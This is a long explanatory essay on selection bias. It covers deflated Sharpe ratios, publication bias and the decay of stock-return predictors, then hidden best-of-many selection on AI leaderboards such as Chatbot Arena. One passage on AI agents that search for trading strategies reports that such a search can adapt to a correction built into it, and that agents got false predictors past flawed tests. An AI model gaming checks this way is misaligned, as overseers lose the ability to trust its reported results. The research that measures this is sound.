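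The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives an example in which the best of 100 strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days. The variance of the Sharpe ratios across the tries is 0.5, and the strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The luck threshold is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. Dividing the strategy's ratio and the threshold by √250 converts them to daily values of 0.158 and 0.113, and the formula then gives 0.90. The usual requirement is 0.95, so the strategy fails. It would have just passed as the best of 46 tries. With bell-curve returns and 100 tries, the result would have been 0.94, so most of the shortfall in this example comes from the extreme losses.

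Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were equal to the luck threshold, its observed ratio would fall below 2.5 about 90% of the time. This does not mean that the strategy has a 90% chance of working. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list this kind of confusion among five common errors in using Sharpe ratios.

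One could instead subtract the luck threshold from the observed ratio, which would leave 0.71. That would probably take off too much here, because V includes real differences between strategies as well as luck. Over five years, luck alone would give the ratios of independent strategies a variance of about 0.2, whereas the variance in the example is 0.5. A threshold based only on the 0.2 would be 1.13 instead of 1.79. Real differences between strategies therefore make the test harder to pass, even though shrinkage treats the extra spread they cause as evidence that some of the strategies are real.

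### Shrinkage and the 12% estimate

Suppose every observed result is a true effect plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the true effect. The variances then add up:

variance of observed results = true variance + noise variance.

Suppose also that true effects average zero across all tries. The best estimate of a true effect is then some fraction of the observed result. The fraction with the smallest average squared error is the covariance between true effects and observed results, divided by the variance of the observed results. Since the noise is unrelated to the true effects, that covariance is just the true variance. Therefore

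share kept = true variance ÷ (true variance + noise variance).

If noise accounts for half of the spread, the estimate keeps half of each result. The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula.

The formula still works for published predictors, even though they are a selected group, if journals select only on the t-statistic and both the true effects and the noise follow bell curves. In that case, published and unpublished predictors with a t-statistic of 3.0 have the same average true effect, so the same correction applies to both. If referees can also recognize good ideas, published predictors will have larger true effects on average than the formula implies.

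Estimating the true variance from published results alone is hard. As in the 2016 catalogue, published t-statistics are too high for luck alone to explain. In the data set that Chen and Zimmermann use in their review, 74 of 207 predictors have t-statistics above 4.0. A worthless predictor exceeds 4.0 about once in 16,000 tries, so producing all 74 by luck would have taken more than a million tries. The published t-statistics fit much better if true effects have a standard deviation of about 3 standard errors, which gives a variance of 9. The noise variance is 1 in the same units, so the share kept is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%.

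*Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2018) applied a more flexible version to 156 predictors from 115 publications. This version lets standard errors differ between predictors and allows for a few exceptionally good predictors. The paper found that 12% of the typical published return is due to publication bias, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Removing that share reduces a typical return of about 8% a year to about 7%. The discount was 10% for the 77 portfolios whose returns could be copied from the original papers.

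Other teams' models give similar averages. According to Chen and Zimmermann's later review, Harvey and colleagues' model implies a discount of 13%, as does Jensen and colleagues' model after its adjustment for publication bias. Harvey and colleagues' 2016 paper doesn't itself report a discount.

The 12% discount depends on how good the ideas in this literature are. If true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.5 standard errors, the share kept would be 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, and the discount would be 80%. Chen and Zimmermann say their estimate applies only to predictors that can survive peer review, not to uncontrolled data mining.

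Even mechanical searches differ a lot. The review cites one search that built 18,113 strategies from accounting variables. About 30% of them had t-statistics beyond 2.0, roughly six times as many as luck would produce. In another search, which covered about two million signals and gave larger companies more weight, the share was 10% to 20%. A discount for a mechanical search would therefore have to be based on that search's own results.

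### Can a 12% discount and a threshold of 3.0 both be right?

The estimate that published returns are 12% too high is an average over published predictors, whose average t-statistic in the 2018 data was 4.3. Requiring a t-statistic of 3.0 instead of 2.0 excludes predictors with t-statistics between the two, and their discount can be much larger than the average. A small average discount therefore doesn't make the higher threshold unnecessary.

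The table below compares discounts at different t-statistics. The third column uses the simple formula with a true standard deviation of 3. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to Harvey and colleagues' model, first with its estimate that 44% of tries are worthless and then with 90% worthless.

| t-statistic | Bonferroni haircut, 50 tests | Shrinkage, simple formula | Shrinkage, 44% of tries worthless | Shrinkage, 90% of tries worthless |
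|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 10% | 45% | 87% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 10% | 21% | 49% |
| 4.0 | 26% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| 6.0 | 11% | 10% | 8% | 8% |

The three versions of shrinkage nearly agree at a t-statistic of 4.0 or more, but at 2.0 they range from 10% to 87%. The simple formula shrinks every effect by the same percentage because it assumes a smooth spread of true effects, with no large group of worthless predictors. Harvey and colleagues' model includes such a group, which produces many of the results that barely pass the threshold.

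An investor who spreads money across all published predictors mainly needs the average discount, and 12% seems a reasonable estimate of the part due to publication bias. Someone considering a single new predictor with a t-statistic of 2.2 needs the top rows of the table. A threshold of 3.0 screens out the predictors whose discount is hardest to estimate, but it also rejects many real ones. The review calculates that, in Harvey and colleagues' own model, 81% of the predictors that pass 1.96 but miss the stricter threshold are real, with an average true effect of 1.6 standard errors.

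Part of the disagreement remains even when both sides answer the same question. Keeping the false discovery rate at 1% requires a threshold of only 1.79 in Chen and Zimmermann's 2018 model, but about 2.9 in Harvey and colleagues' model. Chen and Zimmermann note that the 2016 catalogue covers a broader set of variables, including market-wide sources of risk, but say they can't fully explain the gap. The unknown number of unpublished worthless tries affects the average discount much less than it affects the threshold.

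### AI agents that search for trading strategies

In 2026, several researchers tested AI agents that invent and test trading strategies by themselves. These searches avoid one of the main problems with published predictors because software can record every try.

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) had GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, propose 100 strategies for large US stocks. The model could build strategies only from approved components, none of which used information from the future, and it saw results only for 2017 to 2021. The system deducted realistic trading costs and recorded 102 tries. Gençay then checked the best strategy on data from 2022 to 2025. A second search used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

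| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Deflated Sharpe ratio (a probability) | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best found by GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Best found by Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | −0.33 |
| Holding all the stocks in equal amounts | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Planted strategy that uses the next day's returns | 34.7 | 1.00 | 51.5 |

GPT-4.1's best strategy looked better than holding the stocks, but the luck threshold for its search was 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86 fell short of 0.95. The strategy then earned 4.7% over four years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%. That result supports rejecting the strategy, but it doesn't establish how large the discount should have been. Four years is so short that the 95% confidence interval for the later Sharpe ratio runs from about −0.8 to 1.1.

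The strategy of holding all the stocks passed with a lower Sharpe ratio, 1.15, because it counted as one try, since nobody had searched for it. Against the luck threshold from GPT-4.1's search, the same ratio would have scored only 0.45. The planted strategy also passed, although it was impossible to carry out in practice. Deflation corrects for the number of tries and can't detect a strategy that uses information it shouldn't have.

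A strategy can also fail the test and do well afterwards. In five shorter searches of 18 tries each, GPT-4.1 settled on the same type of strategy every time. All five strategies failed, with deflated Sharpe ratios of 0.15 to 0.29, but they later earned Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, about as much as holding the stocks. Failing the test means only that the evidence was too weak. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2.0, even without correcting for the search. A more capable AI model might find better strategies, but confirming one with a true ratio of 0.6 would take just as many years of data.

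*Alpha-R1* (2025), which describes an AI system that screens predictors, illustrates this problem. It reports deflated Sharpe ratios below 0.95, attributes them to having only one year of returns and a conservative count of tries, and gives more weight to direct comparisons with other methods. One year is too short for most good strategies to pass, but it also makes a high Sharpe ratio more likely by luck, because a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.0 over a single year.

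A positive Sharpe ratio on new data may not be enough either. Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VST*, let a group of AI agents search for predictors of Chinese stock returns. The top 20 of 852 portfolios, chosen on earlier data, had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 out of sample, before trading costs. But the median return of the individual predictors was below the market benchmark's, and the same was true of all seven comparison methods.

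A follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), moved the correction into the search itself, so the agent could accept a strategy only if it exceeded a luck threshold based on the tries so far. Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 ended without an acceptable strategy, while all 16 searches without the rule reported one. In every search, with or without the rule, the confidence interval for the selected strategy's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio included zero.

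Many of the tries were close variants, and 100 of them amounted to only 6 to 8 independent tries. On average, the best of seven independent tries is 1.35 standard errors above the true level, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 independent tries. Counting every variant separately can therefore make the luck threshold too high.

A search can also adapt to a correction placed inside it, which may make the correction less reliable. One alternative is to leave the decision to a separate test that the agent cannot influence. *Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) compares such tests on artificial data, where the researchers knew which predictors were real. AI agents got no false predictors past a fixed test, but they got between 0.26 and 0.85 per submission past three flawed tests, as did simple scripts and a standard search algorithm. The number of false discoveries thus depended on the test and hardly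 at all on what did the searching. The fixed test was strict, though, and a portfolio limited to the predictors it approved earned less than an unrestricted one because approval came late.

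## Why published return predictors weaken

The 12% discount for publication bias comes from the spread of published results, not from the predictors' later returns. Those returns have fallen by much more than 12%, and in most studies by about half. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall is due to overstated returns in the original papers and how much is due to changes in the market, such as investors trading on the published findings.

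### Three periods in the life of a predictor

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff followed 97 predictors from 80 studies in peer-reviewed finance, accounting and economics journals. For each predictor, they built a long-short portfolio from the top and bottom fifths of stocks and divided its history into three periods: the original study's sample, the time from the end of that sample to publication, and the time from publication to 2013. The middle period lasted 56 months on average, because writing and reviewing a paper takes years. It is especially useful because its returns played no part in finding the predictor and most investors had not yet seen the study.

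| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Fall, from the averages | Fall, from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | – | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 31% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 55% | 58% |

The figures that other researchers usually quote are the 26% and 58% in the last column. They come from the regression

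return of predictor i in month t = aᵢ + b₁ × S + b₂ × P + noise.

S equals 1 in months between the end of the sample and publication, P equals 1 in months after publication, and each is 0 otherwise. The constant aᵢ gives each predictor its own normal level, so the regression compares a predictor with its own past, not with other predictors. The estimates are −0.150 percentage points a month for b₁ and −0.337 for b₂. Dividing them by the original 0.582 gives declines of 26% and 58%. Both declines are measured from the original sample, so the 58% includes the 26%.

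The two sets of percentages differ because the simple averages count every predictor equally, while the regression pools all the months and gives more weight to predictors with long records. Suppose two predictors each have an original sample of 300 months. After publication, the first predictor's average return is 0.4 points lower, measured over 300 months, and the second's is 0.2 points lower, measured over 30 months. The simple average of the two falls is 0.30 points, but the regression estimate is about 0.37.

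### From two declines to two bounds

Each explanation for the original returns implies particular values of b₁ and b₂.

| If the original return was | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| entirely due to luck and selection | −0.582 | −0.582 |
| a real pricing error that investors eliminated on publication | 0 | −0.582 |
| real, and investors did not react to the paper | 0 | 0 |
| McLean and Pontiff's estimates | −0.150 | −0.337 |

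The third row includes predictors whose extra return compensates investors for bearing a risk. If a group of stocks earns more because it does badly in recessions, investors who read about it have no reason to buy so much of it that the extra return disappears.

The estimates match none of the pure cases, so McLean and Pontiff split the decline. Luck in the original sample does not carry over to new data, so the 26% drop before publication should contain all of the statistical bias. It may also reflect some early trading by people who had seen a draft or found the pattern themselves, so 26% is an upper bound on the bias. The drop after publication is larger by 32% of the original return. Bias can't explain this extra part, because it had already disappeared from returns in the middle period. McLean and Pontiff attribute the 32% to investors who learned from the papers. They call it a lower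 bound on the effect of informed trading, because some of the earlier 26% may also be due to such trading.

The reasoning is sound if nothing else changed, but the estimates are rough. The standard error of b₁ is 0.077, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop before publication runs from about zero to 52%. The evidence that returns fell further after publication is somewhat stronger, with a p-value of 2.4% for the difference between the two coefficients.

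Other changes may well have contributed to the declines, since trading costs were falling over the same decades. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the average of all the predictors in the same month, which removes anything that lowered them all together. The declines became 31% and 53%. A publication effect remains, but the gap between the two declines shrinks from 32 percentage points to about 23.

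The timing of the decline is also puzzling. If the original returns were partly luck, they should have dropped as soon as the sample ended, but they stayed at about their old level for another 12 months and then fell by more than 0.2 points. Early trading is also hard to reconcile with this timing, because the first public version of a paper appeared 44 months after the end of its sample on average. Returns fell again in the third and fourth years after publication, to more than 0.4 points below their original level. McLean and Pontiff warn against reading too much into single years, because there is little data for each.

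### Signs that investors traded on the papers

If investors acted on the papers, trading volume and short selling should have changed as well as returns. McLean and Pontiff found that the number of shares traded in the portfolios' stocks rose by about 19% after publication, beyond the general rise in trading over time. Short selling changed even more. During the original samples, the share of stock sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher among stocks predicted to do badly than among those predicted to do well. After publication, the difference was about 0.46 points. About half of that increase occurred before publication, which supports the suspicion that trading caused some of the 26% fall in returns between the end of the samples and publication.

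Before publication, a predictor's returns tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished predictors and had almost no relationship with those of published ones. After publication, the pattern reversed. One would expect this if the same funds traded a collection of published strategies, and it is hard to see how luck in the original sample could produce it.

Returns fell further for predictors with higher original returns, perhaps because traders went after the most profitable ones. But the winner's curse would also produce this pattern, so it is weaker evidence of trading's effect than it may seem. McLean and Pontiff acknowledge both explanations.

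Some predictors work mainly among small, volatile companies whose shares are costly and hard to trade in quantity. Investors would find it difficult to eliminate these predictors' returns, so the returns should have declined less. They were indeed higher than other predictors' returns after publication, but they had also been higher before it. Of six measures of trading difficulty, only the dollar volume of trading was clearly related to the size of the decline. The results are consistent with trading costs allowing pricing errors to persist, but they add little evidence that publication caused the decline.

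Returns did not fall to zero despite all this trading. *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication* (Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden, 2025) offers one reason, based on 177 predictors with data up to 2023. The researchers measured alpha, which here reflects how much an investor gains by combining a predictor's portfolio with the overall market in the best proportions. Average alpha was smaller after publication but still clearly positive. However, investors can only know the best proportions afterwards. When the researchers set the proportions using data from before publication, average alpha was close to zero and statistically insignificant. An investor considering one newly published predictor would therefore have had little to gain from it, which may be why trading did not eliminate the rest of the return. Combining many predictors worked better, but in the paper's model even investors who do this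 trade too cautiously to eliminate the returns.

### Markets where the predictors were not discovered

Most predictors were discovered in American data, so foreign markets offer a separate check. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. Their American results resemble McLean and Pontiff's: returns fell 38% between the end of the sample and publication, and 62% after publication. They found no reliable decline after publication in any of the other 38 markets.

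A decline due to selection bias would also be confined to the United States, so this finding doesn't prove that trading caused the American decline. Researchers had picked the predictors for their American returns, so only those returns were exaggerated. Foreign returns contained little or no selection bias, so they would not fall when the bias disappeared.

The level of the foreign returns is more informative. After the original American sample period ended, the predictors earned about two-thirds as much in major foreign markets as they had originally earned in the United States. Nobody had searched those markets in those years to find the predictors, so if the true effects were equally large everywhere, selection exaggerated the American returns by at most about a third of their reported size. But American returns after publication were only 38% of the original. The gap between the foreign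 and American returns, nearly 30% of the original return, is close to McLean and Pontiff's 32%, although it comes from a different comparison. Something seems to have reduced the predictors' returns in the United States but not elsewhere.

Jacobs and Müller suggest that even the American decline before publication was mostly due to trading. They say true effects may be smaller abroad because researchers looked for variables that suit the American market, in which case they estimate the bias would be below a third. They also think barriers to investing across borders kept traders from doing abroad what they did at home. When they limited the comparison to large stocks, or to predictors that had been similarly profitable at home and abroad, some tests did show a decline in major foreign markets.

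However, comparisons between countries depend on how researchers measure performance. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) used Sharpe ratios to test predictors in eight foreign groups of stocks. On average, the predictors kept only 11% of their original Sharpe ratio. But the foreign portfolios held far fewer stocks, which makes their returns more volatile and lowers the ratio even if the predictor works equally well. The share kept was 41% after one adjustment for this and 73% after another.

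Older data conflict more directly with the 26% upper bound, and also with a bias of 12%. Jacobs and Müller describe a study by Linnainmaa and Roberts of 36 American predictors built from accounting figures. The predictors' alphas were about 60% lower both in the years after the original samples and in the years before them. Investors in the earlier years could not have traded on papers that did not yet exist, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the difference to data mining. Part of the conflict may come from changes in accounting practice or in the kinds of companies on the market, which could have made a real predictor weaker in the earlier period. But it would be a coincidence if such changes produced the same shortfall before the samples as after them.

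### Which predictors weakened most

Falck and colleagues asked why some predictors declined more than others. They rebuilt 72 and kept the 60 that had worked reasonably well in the original sample. These predictors' Sharpe ratios were about 43% lower after publication. The researchers then tested whether 11 characteristics could have forecast the size of each decline. Four reflected how easily investors could trade on the predictor at large scale, six were signs of overfitting (adjusting a strategy to accidental features of the historical data), and one was the publication date.

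Publication date alone explained 30% of the variation. On the fitted line, a predictor published in 1990 kept all of its Sharpe ratio, one published in 2000 kept half, and one published in 2010 kept none. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. Declines were larger for predictors whose formulas involved more than two operations and those whose original performance depended heavily on a few stocks. Adding ease of trading raised the total only from 45% to 47%.

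The larger declines among newer predictors fit both explanations. Researchers may have found the real predictors first and then searched harder for weaker ones, or hedge funds may have become quicker to exploit new papers. A third possibility is that all predictors did badly in the later years, which would make the newest ones appear to have declined most even if they were as good as the old ones. The American data end in 2014, so returns after publication cover only about five years for a predictor from 2009, but more than two decades for one from 1990.

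The small role of trading is compatible with McLean and Pontiff's findings, because they explain the average decline in returns, while Falck and colleagues explain why the decline differs between predictors. If traders reduced every predictor's return by exactly 40%, for example, trading would account for most of the average decline but none of the differences between predictors. Taken alone, ease of trading explained 11% of the variation and overfitting explained 15%, a smaller gap than the summary figures suggest. Falck and colleagues conclude that both trading and overfitting contribute to the decline.

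In their data, performance began to weaken about a year and a half before publication, then weakened very quickly, perhaps too quickly for money flowing in from traders to be the cause. The additional decline that McLean and Pontiff found came mostly in the third year after publication and later. The two studies measure performance differently, but they can't both describe the typical pattern.

A low t-statistic was one of the weakest warning signs. Predictors with original t-statistics below 3.0 fell somewhat further on average, but the difference was well within the range of chance. With only 60 predictors, this result doesn't refute the argument for a threshold of 3.0, but it suggests that a t-statistic above 3.0 offers little protection against declines caused by something other than luck.

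### Predictors that came from a mechanical search

If publication causes much of the decline, predictors that nobody published should hold up better. For comparison, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, generated about 29,000 accounting ratios by computer. Each ratio divided either one accounting figure by another or the change in one figure by an earlier value of another. For each published predictor, they selected ratios with t-statistics above 2.0 in that predictor's original sample. They then scaled all the portfolios to have the same return in the original sample and compared their returns after the sample ended.

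Varma's *The Emperor Has No Alpha* gives figures from the paper's latest version, dated December 2025. After their original sample periods, 212 published predictors kept 56% of their returns and the mechanical ones kept about 50%, a difference within the margin of error. Five years of peer review, roughly what a typical paper goes through, added at most a few percentage points.

A theoretical explanation didn't help predictors last either. Those that the original papers explained as compensation for risk lasted no longer than the mechanical ones, although such returns should survive publication. Only predictors whose papers took no position on why they worked showed some sign of doing better. This counts against Harvey and colleagues' proposal to set a lower threshold for predictors that come from economic theory, at least as finance researchers have used theory so far. The data cover papers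 from 1973 to 2016.

Publication may still weaken predictors even though the published and mechanical ones declined by similar amounts, because the two groups are not independent. Chen and colleagues found that the ratios that performed best from 1963 to 1980 included measures of investment, share issuance and accruals (profits that a company has recorded but not yet received in cash). These later became well-known research topics. Anyone trading on a paper about share issuance would also have affected the returns of dozens of similar, unpublished ratios.

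The June 2024 version of the paper follows the best of those early ratios over the next four decades. From 1981 to 2004, their returns were on average no lower than in the period used to select them. After 2004, those returns were about 40% as large as before 1981. Selection can't explain a decline that began 24 years after the selection ended. By 2004, the internet had made trading easier and journals had published papers on most of these topics, so either could have caused the decline.

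The same version also reports a decline that does look like selection. Each June, the researchers ranked all the ratios by their returns over the past 30 years and measured the following year's returns. When every stock counted equally, the group with the most negative returns had an average t-statistic of about −4.2, and its returns shrank by 17%. When larger companies counted for more, the corresponding group had an average t-statistic of about −2.1, and its returns shrank by 57%. One would expect the winner's curse to shrink the second group's returns more, because its t-statistics were closer to zero. General decline over the years may have contributed to both figures.

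Chen and colleagues say they cannot identify why the returns fell. They explain that predictor returns are too noisy to date the decline precisely, so they can't separate the effect of publication from that of new technology. This explanation appears in the conclusion of their paper's latest version, which himaginary (2026) reproduces in *does peer reviewed research help predict stock returns*.

### Cheaper trading or more reading?

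Trading became much cheaper during the period that most of these studies cover. In 2001, for example, American exchanges finished switching from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Brogaard, Nguyen, Putniņš and Zhang examined such changes in a 2024 paper on 204 predictors, with data from 1956 to 2021. According to LeCompte's summary in *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade*, increases in liquidity (the ease of buying and selling without moving the price) were associated with 61% of the decline in the predictors' returns, and publication with a smaller share.

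The effect of cheaper trading is hard to separate from the effect of publication in McLean and Pontiff's results. The median publication year of their predictors was 2001, so for a typical predictor, the years after publication are also the years after the switch to prices in cents. Comparing published and unpublished predictors within each month removes the effect of cheaper trading only if cheaper trading reduced both groups' returns equally. If it reduced returns more for predictors that traders already knew about, some of the apparent effect of publication depended on both publication and cheaper trading.

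Other researchers doubt that liquidity was so important. Quantpedia's *Does High Market Liquidity Cause Vanishing Equity Anomaly Returns?* quotes a study by Auer and Rottmann which found that, with some exceptions, higher liquidity did not bring robust declines in anomaly returns in the United States or most other markets. Shanaev and Ghimire, in *Efficient Scholars*, followed ten famous predictors from 1926 to 2018 and concluded that academic attention, measured by articles and citations on Google Scholar, was the main reason for their decline. An earlier version of McLean and Pontiff's paper also tested citations and found that they explained little once publication date was accounted for. Ten predictors is a small sample. Academic attention and liquidity also both rose over the decades, so the apparent effect of attention could include the effect of cheaper trading.

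The liquidity and publication accounts are easier to reconcile than the percentages suggest. To exploit a pricing error, investors have to know about it and be able to trade on it at a reasonable cost. A paper can tell them about the error and a liquid market lets them trade on it, and it may not be possible to separate how much each contributes to the decline in returns. The disagreement matters to someone deciding whether to publish a trading strategy, but in both accounts the original return was real and later trading reduced it.

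### Overstated at the start, or changed since

Studies disagree more sharply about how much of the return was never real. Estimates run from 12%, in Chen and Zimmermann's work, to about 60%, in Linnainmaa and Roberts's. McLean and Pontiff's upper bound of 26% and the upper bound of about a third from foreign markets are both compatible with the 12%. The lower part of the range seems more likely for published predictors, because several approaches with different weaknesses point to it. The best reason for doubt is that predictors were also weaker in data from before the original samples, which neither publication nor cheaper trading can explain.

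A predictor's return can therefore fall below the reported number because the original estimate was too high or because the market later changed. Suppose a predictor has a reported return of 0.58% a month and later earns 0.24%. If the bias was 12%, the true return during the original sample was about 0.51%. The reported return was 0.07 percentage points too high, and the other 0.27 points disappeared because the market changed. Readers should take off 12% when judging whether the original claim was accurate and 58% when forecasting what the predictor will earn next. Judging the original research by the larger discount would be unfair to the researchers, because that discount includes the effect of later trading.

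Only the first kind of decline results from choosing the best of many tries, so only that kind can support an argument from finance about selection in AI. The second kind would apply to AI only if something comparable to trading can change what a benchmark measures.

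## Which choices among many tries inflate an AI result

The best evidence that reported AI gains are often the best of many tries, at least at large companies, comes from a public leaderboard where outsiders spotted unreleased models. But choosing the best try inflates a result only when that try won partly by luck, and some of the choices behind AI results involve very little luck.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

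Chatbot Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two systems' scores determines how often one should beat the other. A system with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes, ignoring ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on 2 million of these contests, which cover 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025 to find unannounced models. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks raises Meta's total to 43. Academic labs tested no private variants. The paper's conference version adds that one developer tried 27 private variants before releasing a model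 that took second place. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard.

Some evidence suggests the practice was older. Google's Gemini took first place on November 14, 2024, lost it to an OpenAI model on November 20 and regained it a day later with a new version. The researchers doubt that a developer could regain first place so quickly without testing several variants at once.

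They then simulated a developer whose variants' scores vary around 1,200. Testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper says about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match.)

They also tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different release candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

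The identical copies had 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±21 points, so their 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly objects that this is ordinary statistical noise, but ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse. A developer who submits two identical copies and keeps the better score gains 0.56 standard errors of a single score on average, or about 6 points here. The 38-point gap between the larger candidates is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

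### How far the operator's reply meets the charge

LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it has always published results only for publicly available models. It also said on social media that it designed this policy to stop developers from just reporting their highest test score. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by this reply because it does not address the point of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A developer that tests 27 variants can release the one with the highest score, so the published score complies with the policy but is still the highest of 27.

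The policy does address the separate problem of advertising one variant's score while releasing another. That problem still arose with Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its leaderboard entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version and changed its policies.

LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. In its simulation of identical submissions, the best of 50, with 3,000 votes each, gained about 11 points. This looks about right, because with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. For the best of 20 to gain 50 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points,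 more than four times that standard error.

Most of that spread would have to come from real differences between variants. LMArena makes this criticism of an earlier version of the simulation, which showed a gain of 100 points, in its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*. It also argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model. If the winning variant really is better, people who use the released model benefit, and that part of the gain needs no discount.

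LMArena also says the bias disappears as new votes arrive, but if the score still includes the early votes, new votes only dilute their luck. With 2,000 votes from before the choice and 2,000 from after it, half the inflation remains. It takes 18,000 new votes to reduce it to a tenth. Under the policy at the time, LMArena could announce a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing, so the score at launch, when most people hear about it, could contain all of the inflation. LMArena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive, but only if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. If a developer tested exactly ten, with 2,000 votes each, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average and would not be marked as provisional.

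The reply therefore does not refute the charge of selection, but it greatly lowers the estimate of how much luck adds. A dozen points would matter little between models 100 points apart, but can still change the ranking of models with close scores, as shown by the four models that ranked between Cohere's identical copies.

Private testing also has a benefit unrelated to luck, because each variant collects prompts from real users. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself. Correcting a score for the number of tries would not remove any advantage gained from the extra data.

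### Judging a lead when the number of tries is secret

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its lead over a rival stops being statistically significant. A lead stays significant after more tries if the variants' errors are more alike. Depending on the assumed similarity, 27 variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent tries.

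Similarity between model variants is hard to measure, so variants that look almost identical can count as several separate tries or as hardly more than one. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU with 14,042 items and GSM8K with 1,319. Across all the items, the versions' results had a correlation of about 0.90, which suggests near-copies. But the overall score was a simple average of the two benchmarks, and GSM8K contributed about 91% of the noise in that average because it has so few items. The versions also agreed much less on GSM8K, so the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as the random draw.

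Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, another public ranking. The top model in its first version led a rival by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would remain significant with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants at the similarity levels they measured in public models, or about eight after they allowed for errors in their other estimates. Of 394 comparisons on the same leaderboard between neighboring models from different developers, 391 were not significant even if each developer had made only one try.

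They suggest that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they had and to provide a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. The record matters because the calculation doesn't cover variants that a developer creates in response to earlier results.

### Random seeds and repeated runs

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. The same AI system gets different scores on the same items with different seeds. A team that runs a benchmark ten times, changing only the seed, and reports the highest score is selecting only for luck. Users can't benefit from the winning seed because they can't know which seed will do best on their own questions.

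A training seed is different because changing it produces a different model. If the developer releases the best-scoring model, users get any real advantage it has, but the luck in its test score doesn't carry over.

Repeated runs are hard to detect from outside, but published figures sometimes change. OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after publishing it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which draws on reporting by Fortune. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, that the model version, software and grading are often still changing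 in the last hours before a launch. We can't tell from the revisions alone which explanation is right. But OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. That is enough for the best of several runs to show a small gain even when the model hasn't improved.

### Prompts and agent software

A developer can also try several prompts, or several versions of the software that lets a model act as an agent. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that scores depend on the wording of the prompt, the testing tool and the randomness setting. The choice of company to run the model for the tester made the largest difference, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some of these differences are luck and will disappear on new test items, but others are real, and a user who copies the setup will get them too.

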